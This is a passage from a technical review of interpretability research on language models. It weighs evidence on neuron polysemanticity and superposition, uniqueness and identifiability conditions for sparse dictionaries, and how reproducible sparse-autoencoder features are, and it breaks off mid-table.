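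Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) conducted the most systematic early study of language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They tested seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 features such as a text's language or a word's part of speech. For each feature, they trained a classifier that could use at most $k$ neurons of a layer. If $k = 1$ is enough, a single neuron tracks the feature. If the classifier needs several neurons, and each also responds to many other things, the layer may be storing the feature in superposition.

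The results differed by depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that combinations of polysemantic neurons in early layers represented compound words such as "social security". In the middle layers, they found neurons that each seemed dedicated to one broader property, such as whether the text is Python code, though they did not think they could draw firm conclusions about monosemanticity. They also looked for large weights combined with negative biases, which suppress interference in toy models. By that measure, the first quarter of the layers had substantially more superposition than the rest.

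Polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores French as $(1, 1)$ and legal text as $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the layer has as many dimensions as concepts. The two directions are perpendicular, so a complete dictionary with the right two atoms separates the concepts perfectly. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the same distinction between what neurons respond to and how many concepts a layer holds.

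Gurnee and colleagues could also argue that early layers are short of neurons because possible word sequences vastly outnumber them. But a model doesn't need a separate unit for every sequence. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) found that in some early layers of OPT-66B, more than 70% of neurons were never active on a large and varied collection of text. Many of the others detected particular tokens or short phrases. It's hard to see why a model that was short of neurons would leave most of a layer inactive. The Pythia models are much smaller, though, so their early layers could have been short of neurons even if OPT-66B's weren't.

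The stronger conclusion became standard anyway. The philosophical paper *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) presents superposition, even in the MLP's wider space, as the reason for using SAEs.

### The case for reading neurons directly

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues compared neurons with SAE atoms as units for explaining one behavior of Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to continue phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" with a verb that matched the subject in number. For each kind of unit, they estimated every unit's effect on the choice between the two verb forms, kept the units with the largest effects, and set the others to their average values.

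About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and replacing their activations with averages removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE atoms were no smaller, although the SAEs had 32,768 atoms per layer and each layer has only 14,336 neurons. The result partly depends on the method of estimating effects. Neurons did somewhat worse than the SAEs with integrated gradients, an older method, but matched them with the newer RelP.

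Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse because they measured SAEs against the $d$ coordinates of the MLP's output $y$ instead of against the neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from those coordinates are about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. The output is a linear function of the neurons' activations, so the difference comes from the choice of axes. The network applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons, but it does nothing comparable along the coordinates of $y$. The study therefore supports the neurons in particular as a complete dictionary for the hidden layer. A PCA of the same layer would have as many atoms, but it would mix the neurons together.

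In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and the auditors don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. By contrast, in 2023 the median neuron in a study by Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

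The contrast depends partly on what counts as one concept. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who knows how the neuron developed sees one concept with offshoots, while someone who sees only the inputs that activate it might count two or three. Cammarata concedes that the 90% figure depends on such choices and on how many weak activations to include, so it is a rough estimate.

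The essay also proposes an alternative to superposition. Cammarata trained versions of an image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered coarser concepts instead of packing unrelated things together. A small network had one neuron for cars in general where a bigger network had several for particular kinds of car. If language models behave the same way, a shortage of neurons leads to fewer concepts, and it makes little sense to ask how many concepts need to fit into a layer of a given size.

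Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, complemented the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many small MLPs (the experts) and a router picks a few of them for each token. Keeping only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts on each token, and setting the rest to zero, raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

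Another approach is to look at a neuron's output rather than what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

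The words "at once" make this result narrower than it may seem. A neuron could help with unrelated concepts in different contexts, if later layers use the same vector differently in each, and still pass the test. The figure also relies on the J-lens, which translates a vector inside the model into concepts by averaging its estimated effects over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that very noisy gradients at some of these positions corrupt the average.

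### Weak activations and missing concepts

The optimistic results mostly concern strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a judge could distinguish texts that activate one unit from texts that activate another. Neurons did about as well as the atoms of a learned dictionary when the test used only each neuron's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it sampled from the whole range. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even the neurons most relevant to a concept are consistently polysemantic, but that different concepts tend to activate a neuron to different degrees, with little overlap. The two sides may be describing different parts of the same neuron's activation range.

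How much the weak activations matter depends on the purpose. Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert activations to zero did little harm to predictions on the text Tigges and colleagues used. However, a small average effect could hide a large effect on rare inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what the text contained and whether the findings would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

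Shabalin and Piotrowski also came closest to testing whether an MLP holds more concepts than it has neurons. They used *transcoders*, which have a wide, sparse hidden layer like SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. Each transcoder atom has an input direction and an output direction, so one can check whether it matches a neuron. They trained transcoders of several sizes on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, running each size twice with different random initializations. They called an atom stable if the other run contained a close match.

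| Transcoder atoms | Stable atoms | Stable atoms that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

The layer has 10,240 neurons, or 20,480 poles. Making the transcoder about 30 times larger only raised the number of stable atoms from 9,800 to 22,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare the 22,000 to the number of poles, which suggests that the layer holds about as many concepts as poles. But the two numbers are close partly by coincidence, because fewer than half of the stable atoms in the largest transcoder match a neuron. The other 11,500 or so could include concepts without a neuron of their own, though they are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that the dictionary's size would suggest.

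The atoms without a matching neuron seem to capture little of how the MLP computes. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's response to small changes in the input with the MLP's own response, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in direction. The whole transcoder and the neuron-like atoms alone each scored about 0.3, while the other atoms scored about 0.05. Neuron-like atoms were rare in the early layers but made up over half of all activations from the middle of the model on. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers have the most superposition, though the neuron-like share in those layers also depends on how the transcoder's training starts.

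The best evidence for concepts that individual neurons don't represent comes from two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the transcoder had an atom that activated most strongly on the right phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. Still, these atoms may just be shortcuts for common combinations, like French contracts in the earlier example. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model really represents the extra concepts they found.

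They also compared neurons and transcoders as replacements for the MLP. Keeping only the strongest neurons gave poor results at first, with an FVU above 1. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, the neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than the transcoders did, but their FVU stayed substantially higher. The comparison slightly favors the neurons, because the linear map was trained to preserve the model's predictions, while a standard transcoder is trained only to reproduce the layer's output. Even so, some of what transcoders add to reconstruction apparently has little effect on the model's predictions.

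### How many neurons each token needs

The 2.9% result of Tigges and colleagues comes from a single model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needs on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose about sixfold in Qwen3, 2.3-fold in OLMo and 1.4-fold in Granite. The increases differ partly because the Gemma models span a 100-fold range of sizes and the Granite models only a fourfold range.

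Which of the two trends matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to read everything the model is doing on one token faces 20 times as many active neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. For superposition, the number of active neurons per layer relative to the width of the residual stream is more informative. The smallest model has 18 layers and needs about 780 neurons in each, for a residual stream of 640 dimensions. The largest has 62 layers and needs about 4,600 in each, for 5,376 dimensions. That is 1.2 active neurons per dimension in the smallest model and 0.86 in the largest, so the largest is slightly sparser by this measure.

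These codes are still much denser than an SAE's. A typical SAE describes an activation with a few dozen atoms, while 4,600 nonzero coefficients in every layer are too many for a person to read. The comparison is unequal, though, because replacing every MLP's output with a reconstruction from a few dozen atoms would probably raise the loss by much more than 2.9%. The 200 neurons of Arora and colleagues are consistent with these larger codes, since they control only a choice between two verb forms, while the codes here cover everything the model predicts.

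The mixture-of-experts result also looks less impressive when all the active neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left one expert in each layer untouched because it runs on every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. If the neurons to keep are chosen from all the active ones, 12% are enough, or about 550 per layer. In two other mixture-of-experts models, expert neurons looked unusually selective mainly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead made the neurons look almost as selective. The group hasn't run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

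### What readable neurons imply for the residual stream

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that if both spaces used superposition, interference would build up, and correcting it probably wouldn't be worthwhile. Another is that the residual stream needs much more compression. By the end of the model, 100 to 300 neurons share each of its dimensions (last column of the first table). Linsefors presents this view as a belief, backed partly by work on toy models, and it is compatible with most of the evidence on both sides.

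The more readable the neurons are, the stronger the case for superposition in the residual stream. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 51,200 poles. If 90% of them have one main job, as Cammarata estimates, each layer has about 46,000 single-job poles for 5,120 dimensions, or nine per dimension. Some poles may share a job, but unless each job recurs on at least nine poles on average, a single layer has more jobs than dimensions, and the model has 64 layers.

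Neurons with different jobs don't necessarily represent separate concepts in the residual stream, however. Neurons can detect combinations of concepts, and ten perpendicular concepts form 45 pairs, so 45 neurons with different jobs could all read from the same ten dimensions. Their outputs would count as additional concepts only if later layers treated them as separate. Some neurons also divide up a single quantity. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined eight transcoder atoms for Gemma 3 4B that each respond to a different position within a line of text, and found that seven of them each closely track a single neuron. Counting those as seven concepts would be misleading if the model's concept is position, which it represents along a curve.

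Readable neurons are a serious challenge for SAEs trained on the hidden layer, such as the one Bricken and colleagues used. The neurons there already form a complete dictionary with no reconstruction error, so a learned dictionary has to improve on that. The challenge is weaker for the residual stream, where many SAEs now operate. The neurons also provide a dictionary for that space, but it is overcomplete, like an SAE's, and it omits whatever the attention blocks write, since those blocks have no neurons.

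None of this shows that $d$ atoms are enough for the residual stream, which anyone using PCA or ICA there would want to know. The closest test is Arora and colleagues' comparison, in which circuits built from the $d$ coordinates of the MLP's output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. But those coordinates are arbitrary axes, and a better-chosen set of $d$ directions might give much smaller circuits.

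## When an overcomplete dictionary has a unique answer

If the residual stream holds more than $d$ concepts, only an overcomplete dictionary can give each of them its own atom. But every activation then has infinitely many exact codes. With 3,072 atoms in 768 dimensions, and ignoring the offset $b$, the solutions of $x = Dz$ form a flat set with at least 2,304 dimensions. Reading concepts off a code makes sense only if some rule selects one of these solutions. Sparsity can do that under conditions that signal processing researchers worked out long before SAEs became popular. Their basic results assume a known dictionary, but an SAE must learn its atoms from the activations it decomposes.

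### Spark

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its atoms that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero. If the spark is greater than $2k$, an activation has at most one exact code with $k$ or fewer active atoms.

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) includes a short proof. Suppose $z$ and $z'$ are two such codes for the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, and $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. If any entry were nonzero, $2k$ or fewer atoms would be linearly dependent, contradicting the spark condition. The condition is also necessary if coefficients can have either sign. When $2k$ or fewer atoms are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero, and moving half of its terms to the other side of the equation gives two codes for one activation.

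The three vectors at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, so they guarantee unique codes only for $k = 1$. Uniqueness fails at $k = 2$ because $v_1 + v_2 + v_3 = 0$ can be rearranged as $v_1 + v_2 = -v_3$, so the same vector can represent either French legal text or a negative amount of recipe.

Any 769 vectors in 768 dimensions are dependent, so the spark can't exceed 769. Randomly drawn atoms reach this maximum, however many there are, which allows unique codes with up to 384 active atoms. That seems ample for an SAE with $k = 64$. Computing the spark is NP-hard, so no efficient method for large dictionaries is known. Checking just the groups of ten atoms in a dictionary of 3,072 would take about $2 \times 10^{28}$ tests.

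A single linear dependence among a few atoms can also ruin the guarantee. If a dictionary has atoms for French, legal text and French contracts, and the third is an exact combination of the other two, the spark is at most 3, no matter how well spaced the remaining atoms are. Trained atoms will rarely be exact combinations of just a few others. But three atoms that almost lie in a plane have the same effect on the spark as three perpendicular ones, so the generic figure of 384 is too high for approximate reconstructions.

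### Coherence and the Welch bound

Coherence, written $\mu$, is much easier to compute, because it only requires comparing pairs of atoms. It also gives a lower bound on the spark. Suppose $s$ unit-length atoms are dependent. Take the one with the largest weight and solve for it:

$$a_1 = c_2 a_2 + \dots + c_s a_s, \qquad |c_i| \le 1$$

The inner product of the left side with $a_1$ is 1, and that of the right side is at most $(s-1)\mu$. So $s$ is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, and codes are unique whenever

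$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

Donoho and Elad proved the bound on the spark in 2003, and it holds for every dictionary, as *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) notes. The three vectors in the plane have $\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so the bound gives a spark of at least 3, which is its true value. Low coherence also helps algorithms find the sparsest code. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a condition under which two standard methods, minimizing the L1 norm and adding atoms one at a time, both succeed.

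Overcomplete dictionaries can't have arbitrarily low coherence. The Welch bound, mentioned earlier as a limit on average overlap, also limits the largest overlap, since a maximum can't be smaller than an average:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}$$

For $d = 768$ and $m = 3{,}072$, the right side is about 0.031. A dictionary with that coherence would guarantee unique codes for only up to 16 active atoms, and one of this size may not exist. Random atoms have a coherence of about 0.19, which guarantees unique codes for only up to 3 active atoms. Since coherence depends on the worst pair, a single pair with a cosine of $\tfrac{1}{3}$ reduces the guarantee to one active atom. Guaranteeing unique codes for $k = 64$ at an expansion factor of 4 would require activations with at least 12,098 dimensions, even if the atoms were perfectly spaced.

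Compressed sensing gives more lenient results because it considers random dictionaries and, in some cases, typical codes rather than the worst ones. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) writes the condition that Elhage and colleagues used in terms of $k$, requiring that $d$ exceed a constant times $k \ln(m/k)$. For 64 active atoms out of 3,072, that product is about 248, so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is below 3. One can also calculate that, for random dictionaries of this size, minimizing the L1 norm starts to fail on typical codes at around 200 active atoms.

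| Criterion for $d = 768$, $m = 3{,}072$ | Active atoms allowed |
|---|---|
| Coherence, random atoms | 3 |
| Coherence, lowest value the Welch bound permits | 16 |
| L1 minimization, random atoms, nearly all codes | about 200 |
| Spark, random atoms | 384 |

An SAE with $k = 64$ falls between the worst-case and typical-case limits. The typical-case limit is probably too generous for language models, because it assumes that active atoms are chosen at random. Concepts that occur together, such as French and French cooking, may well have directions that overlap more than those of randomly chosen concepts.

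An SAE can fail the spark and coherence conditions and still have unambiguous codes, because the conditions don't account for most SAEs having nonnegative codes. For example, a dictionary made of $d$ perpendicular axes and their opposites has a spark of 2 and a coherence of 1, so it fails both conditions even for $k = 1$. But every activation has exactly one sparsest nonnegative code in that dictionary.

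Approximation error is a more serious problem. In *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006) note that finding sparse codes for noisy data is generally unstable, but prove that it is stable if the codes are sparse enough and the dictionary is favorable. SAEs leave quite large errors. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 SAEs that used 64 active atoms and left 10.8% of the variance unexplained. If the active atoms were roughly perpendicular and contributed equally, each would account for about 1.4% of the variance, so the error is nearly eight times one atom's contribution. Removing one active atom, or swapping it for an unrelated one, would make little difference to the reconstruction. So even when the exact code is unique, the data may not determine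 which weakly active atoms belong in an approximate one.

### Learning the dictionary as well

So far we have assumed that the dictionary is known. An SAE also has to learn the atoms, and two different dictionaries might explain the same activations equally well. A model is *identifiable* if the distribution of activations determines it, apart from harmless changes such as the order of the atoms.

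Squires and Ravikumar describe a general way to prove identifiability. They treat a concept extraction method as a model made up of a distribution of codes and a rule that turns a code into an activation. Under the paper's assumptions, if two models produce the same distribution of activations, some function converts the codes of one into the codes of the other. The converted codes must still satisfy the method's assumption about codes (for instance, at most $k$ nonzero entries), and the rule that turns them into activations must still be of the permitted kind (for instance, linear). The model is identifiable if the only conversions that meet both requirements are harmless.

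If a sparse dictionary's activations are exact linear combinations of its atoms, its codes have at most $k$ active atoms, and its spark exceeds $2k$, then any conversion must be linear and preserve sparsity. With $k = 2$, the permitted codes fill planes such as French–legal and French–recipe, and a conversion must map each plane onto another permitted plane. These two planes meet along the French axis, and their images also meet along a single axis, so the conversion sends French to exactly one concept in the other model. The same argument applies to every concept and every $k$ below $m$, so only the order and scale of the atoms are left undetermined.

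This theorem is encouraging for overcomplete dictionaries, but it assumes unlimited data in which every combination of $k$ concepts occurs. With 3,072 concepts and $k = 64$, there are about $10^{134}$ combinations, while SAEs train on billions of activations. If French and legal text always occurred together in fixed proportions, no method could separate their directions using activations alone.

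SAE training doesn't enforce the spark condition either. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking it after training with bounds such as the one from coherence, because computing the spark is too hard. In 768 dimensions with $k = 64$, the coherence check can't succeed for any dictionary of 3,072 or more atoms, since the bound guarantees uniqueness for at most 16 active atoms even if the atoms are perfectly spaced. A dictionary that did pass would be identifiable only among models that meet the same assumptions, and the network's real concepts might not meet them. An extra atom for French contracts, as in the earlier example, can also lower an SAE's loss even if the network stores French and legal text separately.

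### Why ICA can find axes that PCA can't

ICA and PCA usually use at most $d$ linearly independent atoms, so the codes are unique once the atoms are chosen. ICA chooses atoms to make the coefficients statistically independent, while PCA chooses perpendicular directions in order of variance.

Suppose two independent concepts each take the values $-1$ and $1$ equally often, and their directions are perpendicular. The activations are the four corners of a square, $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, the corners become $(\pm\sqrt{2}, 0)$ and $(0, \pm\sqrt{2})$. Both coordinates still have a variance of 1 and are still uncorrelated, so PCA can't distinguish the turned axes from the original ones. But the turned coordinates are not independent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't, so the turned axes fail ICA's independence criterion.

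ICA would fail if both concepts had a Gaussian distribution. The activations would form a round cloud, and any two perpendicular axes would give independent coefficients. In Squires and Ravikumar's framework, assuming linearity, independence and unit variance still allows arbitrary rotations. Also assuming that at most one concept is Gaussian leaves only reorderings and sign changes. Comon's 1994 result establishes this without requiring sparsity.

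PCA's axes are also unique, up to sign, when all the variances differ. This makes PCA reproducible, but it doesn't mean that each axis matches a separate concept. For example, if two independent concepts have equal variance and their directions are 60 degrees apart, PCA's first axis lies halfway between them and has three times the variance of the second. Neither axis matches a concept, even with unlimited data, because PCA's axes must be perpendicular. ICA can recover both directions if the concepts aren't Gaussian.

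ICA's guarantee depends on independence, which is doubtful for concepts in text. French and accented letters, for example, aren't independent. Standard linear ICA also assumes no more concepts than dimensions, so it doesn't solve superposition. But unlike an SAE, it doesn't need a bound on the number of active concepts when its assumptions hold.

### What a one-pass encoder misses

Even with the right dictionary and a unique sparsest code, an SAE may not find that code. Its encoder predicts the code in one pass instead of searching for it, which is called amortized inference. The *amortization gap* is the difference between the encoder's codes and the best available ones. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation.

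The three vectors in the plane show why a standard encoder can't always recover the unique answer. Before the ReLU, the encoder's score for an atom is an inner product with the activation plus a constant. The score for $v_1$ should be 1 when the activation is $v_1$, $v_1 + v_2$ or $v_1 + v_3$. Because these three points don't lie on a line, the only function of this form that equals 1 at all three is the constant 1. The encoder would then give $v_1$ a score of 1 on every activation, including $v_2$ alone.

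O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity can't recover all sparse codes when up to $k \ge 2$ of the $m$ concepts can be active in any combination and compressed sensing allows their recovery from fewer than $m$ dimensions. Earlier proofs that simple autoencoders can succeed don't contradict this, because they cover only particular data distributions or training that starts near the solution.

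They then measured the gap on artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer produced codes that correlated nearly 10% more strongly with the true codes than the standard encoder's did, and a search starting from the SAE's codes did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding recovered both codes and atoms about 10% better than the SAE. A poor encoder also leads to worse atoms, because training uses the encoder's codes to adjust each atom.

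On GPT-2, O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders for dictionaries of 16,896 atoms, 22 times the dimension of the activations. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder lowered the normalized error from 0.061 to 0.055 and the average L0 from about 36 to 31. It also raised the median score for how well descriptions of the atoms predicted their activity from about 0.6 to 0.83. Iterative sparse coding scored no better than the SAE, but they hadn't optimized it for this scale. The result only partly counts against Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder would find features the network can't use, because an interpretable atom isn't necessarily one that later layers use, and O'Neill and colleagues can't yet explain the size of the improvement.

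Another option is to build the search into the SAE. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) do this in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* with matching pursuit, which picks one atom at a time. It subtracts the offset from the activation and finds the atom that has the largest inner product with the result. That inner product becomes the atom's coefficient. It then subtracts the atom's contribution and repeats the process on what is left.

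For $v_1 + v_2$, the one-pass encoder from the earlier example returns $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0)$, with a squared error of 0.25. Matching pursuit starts with a tie between $v_1$ and $v_2$. If it picks $v_1$, with a coefficient of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, the remainder's inner product with $v_2$ is $\tfrac{3}{4}$, and the squared error after two steps is 0.19. After four steps, the code is $(\tfrac{7}{8}, \tfrac{15}{16}, 0)$ and the squared error is 0.012. Subtracting $v_1$ first compensates for the overlap that made the one-pass encoder underestimate $v_2$.

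Costa and colleagues tested this mainly on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructed the images better than four standard types at every sparsity level tested. With ten selection steps, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while standard SAEs with ten active atoms leveled off. The matching-pursuit SAE's dictionary was more coherent than the others, but the atoms it selected for any one image overlapped less. One-pass encoders work reliably only when coherence is low, so they push training toward nearly perpendicular atoms. The modest overlap between an SAE's atoms may therefore partly reflect its encoder rather than the network. But MNIST images have 784 pixels, so 1,000 atoms give an expansion factor of only about 1.3, far below that of most language model SAEs.

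### How many atoms recur across training runs

If SAEs recovered a unique dictionary, retraining them from a different random start should give the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs of 32,768 atoms on an MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the atoms of the two SAEs one to one to maximize total similarity. They counted an atom as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction were matched to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

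Only 42% of the atoms were shared, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's atoms appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these atoms still had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its cosine with its partner in another run was about 0.1. A clear description of an atom is therefore weak evidence that another run would find it.

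Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs in larger dictionaries and with more active atoms. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar trend. Two runs shared 91.8% of their atoms when the dictionary had 512, 87.0% when it had 4,096 and 54.5% when it had 32,768, although the largest SAE also had twice as many active atoms as the others. The number of shared atoms still rose from 470 to 17,856, so the larger dictionaries contained more reproducible directions, along with many more that were not reproducible.

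The amount of training data also affects how reproducible an SAE's atoms are. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The share of closely matching atoms rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction needed less data and was already fairly close to the reference with 5 million tokens.

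More training data makes SAEs more consistent across runs, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and $k = 64$. On average, an atom from one run had a match, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the other 95 runs. Around 52% of atoms were stable, recurring in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. As training data increased to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share leveled off at about 8%. The 75% isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because it doesn't require the encoder rows to match and comes from a different model and site.

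The type of SAE made a large difference. (JumpReLU, in the table below, learns a separate threshold for each atom.)

| SAE type | L0 | FVU | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.098 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
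| TopK | 80 | 0.098 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable, but its error was about 1.5 times that of a TopK SAE with similar L0. Among the TopK SAEs, allowing more active atoms improved reconstruction but made the atoms less reproducible, which is consistent with the uniqueness theorems. This tradeoff isn't fixed, since a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 93 reached the same FVU as a TopK SAE with an L0 of 80 and had a third as many unstable atoms. A dominant direction in the activations, as in Delisle and Tan's experiments, can also cause instability.

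Unstable atoms matter less on average. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones. Removing them damaged reconstruction and the model's predictions much less, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency. Descriptions of unstable atoms also mentioned word fragments far more often.

These atoms rarely recur individually, but the subspaces they span do. The main directions of one run's unstable atoms captured another run's unstable atoms nearly as well as that run's own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognize unstable atoms by their direction also worked about as well on other runs. By one measure, these subspaces cover 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, against about 80% for stable atoms, though part of that difference may arise because there are far fewer unstable atoms. Two random subspaces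 of that size would overlap a lot, so the classifier and the comparison of main directions are better evidence that the subspaces recur than overlap alone.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern on artificial data with 100 true directions in 32 dimensions. They placed 80 of the directions generically and the other 20 in a single plane. Across training runs, SAEs found the 80 nearly every time. The other 20 had a recurrence rate of only about 25%, although the atoms learned for that part of the data still occupied similar subspaces. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so this dictionary has a spark of at most 3, far below the 17 the theorem requires when 8 atoms are active. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for any of the 100 directions, although most are recoverable in practice. The experiment shows that crowded subspaces can produce unstable atoms, but it doesn't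 show that they produce all the unstable atoms in GPT-2.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable atoms disappeared, although automatic descriptions of the remaining atoms could still score well. Stability therefore reflects something the network learned, but a stable atom may not match a concept the network uses. For example, an atom for French contracts could recur in every run simply because French contracts are common in the data.

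## What one atom of a sparse autoencoder stands for at different dictionary sizes

Changing the size of an SAE's dictionary changes what its atoms represent in fairly predictable ways, whereas retraining it at the same size changes some of its atoms by chance. A larger dictionary divides the same activations more finely, and a very small one merges concepts that a larger one keeps apart. The number of atoms is therefore not a measure of how many concepts a network has, and shrinking an SAE to the size of a PCA changes what its atoms represent.

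### Splitting

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. When Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 512 atoms, a single atom was active on all base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three base64 atoms. One responds more to letters, another responds more to digits, and the third responds to base64 that decodes to readable text. A dictionary of 16,384 had many more base64 atoms. The researchers call this *feature splitting*.

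These finer distinctions can reflect differences in the model's predictions. The digit atom raises the probability of another digit much less than the letter atom does, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. A general atom for "the" in mathematical text makes continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a finer one for machine learning text does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One of the dictionaries has over a hundred atoms for "the" in different contexts. As the dictionary grows, atoms can merge as well as split, so the refinements don't form a tree.

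Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters, and that a smaller dictionary summarizes each cluster with a few broader atoms. If so, dictionary size changes only the level of detail, and a dictionary of any size is accurate at its own level. Later work found distortions in both the smallest and the largest dictionaries.

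### Absorption

Some splitting is harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one atom for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a lowercase l, which can be used together to detect "starts with L". The paper also reports a worse kind, *feature absorption*, in which a broad atom remains but does not activate on some inputs it should cover, because a narrower atom activates on them instead.

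The sparsity rule rewards this whenever one concept implies another. Suppose a network stores "starts with S" as the unit vector $u_1$ and the word "short" as a perpendicular unit vector $u_2$. The word always starts with S, so its activation is $u_1 + u_2$, and $u_2$ never occurs alone. Two different dictionaries, each with two atoms, reconstruct everything exactly:

| Atoms | Code for other S words | Code for "short" | Sum of coefficients for "short" |
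|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ and $u_2$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
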